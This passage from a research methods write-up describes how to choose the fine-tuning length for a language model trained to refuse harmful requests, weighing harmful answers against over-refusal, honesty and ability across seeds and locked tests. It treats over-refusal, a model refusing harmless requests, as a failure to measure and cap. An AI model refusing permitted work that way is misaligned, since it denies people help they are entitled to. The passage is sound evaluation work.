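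3. Train three seeds for 16 epochs with a decaying learning rate. In batches of 50, each epoch takes 60 updates and the whole run takes 960. Save the model after 0.25, 0.5, 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 8, 12 and 16 epochs. The close spacing at the start reflects evidence that over-refusal can develop within a few hundred updates. Sixteen epochs is a guess based on reasoning experiments, in which most models had nearly fitted their examples by then.

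4. Test the starting model and every checkpoint. Record refusals, graded harmfulness, honesty and ability, along with accuracy on the opening tokens of the training refusals. The last of these is a reasonable marker of when the model has nearly fitted its refusals, but nobody has validated it.

5. Choose a length using limits set in advance. For example, a developer might allow at most five points more over-refusal than in the starting model and a loss of at most four points in honesty or ability. Average the three seeds, discard the lengths that break a limit, and find the one with the fewest harmful answers. If a shorter run is within the margin of error, choose the shorter one. The limits are value judgements, and the preference for shorter runs is a precaution.

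6. Train five new seeds for the chosen length and five for three epochs, a common default. Let the learning rate decay fully in each run and keep only the last checkpoint. This step has good support, because a mid-run checkpoint isn't equivalent to a finished short run.

7. Decide which seed to release before opening the locked tests, then test all ten models once. Release the model with the chosen length only if that length still does better on average and the model itself stays within the limits. Otherwise use the three-epoch version, subject to the same limits. Choosing the best of the five seeds on the locked tests would bring back the problem they were meant to prevent.

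Small tests in the fifth step can make the best-scoring checkpoint look safer than it is. Suppose ten checkpoints all give harmful answers to 10% of requests. With 500 prompts, the standard error is 1.3 points, and the best of ten independent results would look about two points better than the true rate. With 50 prompts, it would look about six points better. Checkpoints tested on the same prompts share some of their errors, so the real bias should be smaller.

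Running more seeds helps catch rare failures, but five are not enough to rule them out. If one run in five goes wrong, there is a 33% chance that none of five runs will show the problem, compared with 51% for three. The model chosen for release therefore has to pass the tests itself, however well the other runs did.

The procedure requires about 82,000 answers, 62,000 to choose the length and 20,000 for the final comparison. A developer with less time could drop the checkpoints at 0.25, 6 and 12 epochs before reducing the number of prompts.

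If no run length stays within the limits, training for longer is unlikely to help. If the model refuses too many harmless requests that look harmful, the dataset needs more matched harmless examples. A lower learning rate, a penalty on ordinary questions, or some mixed-in general data may help if the model loses honesty or general ability. If harmful answers are still becoming rarer at epoch 16 and the other measures are steady, a longer run is worth trying, alongside one of the same length that replaces some of the repeats with new requests.
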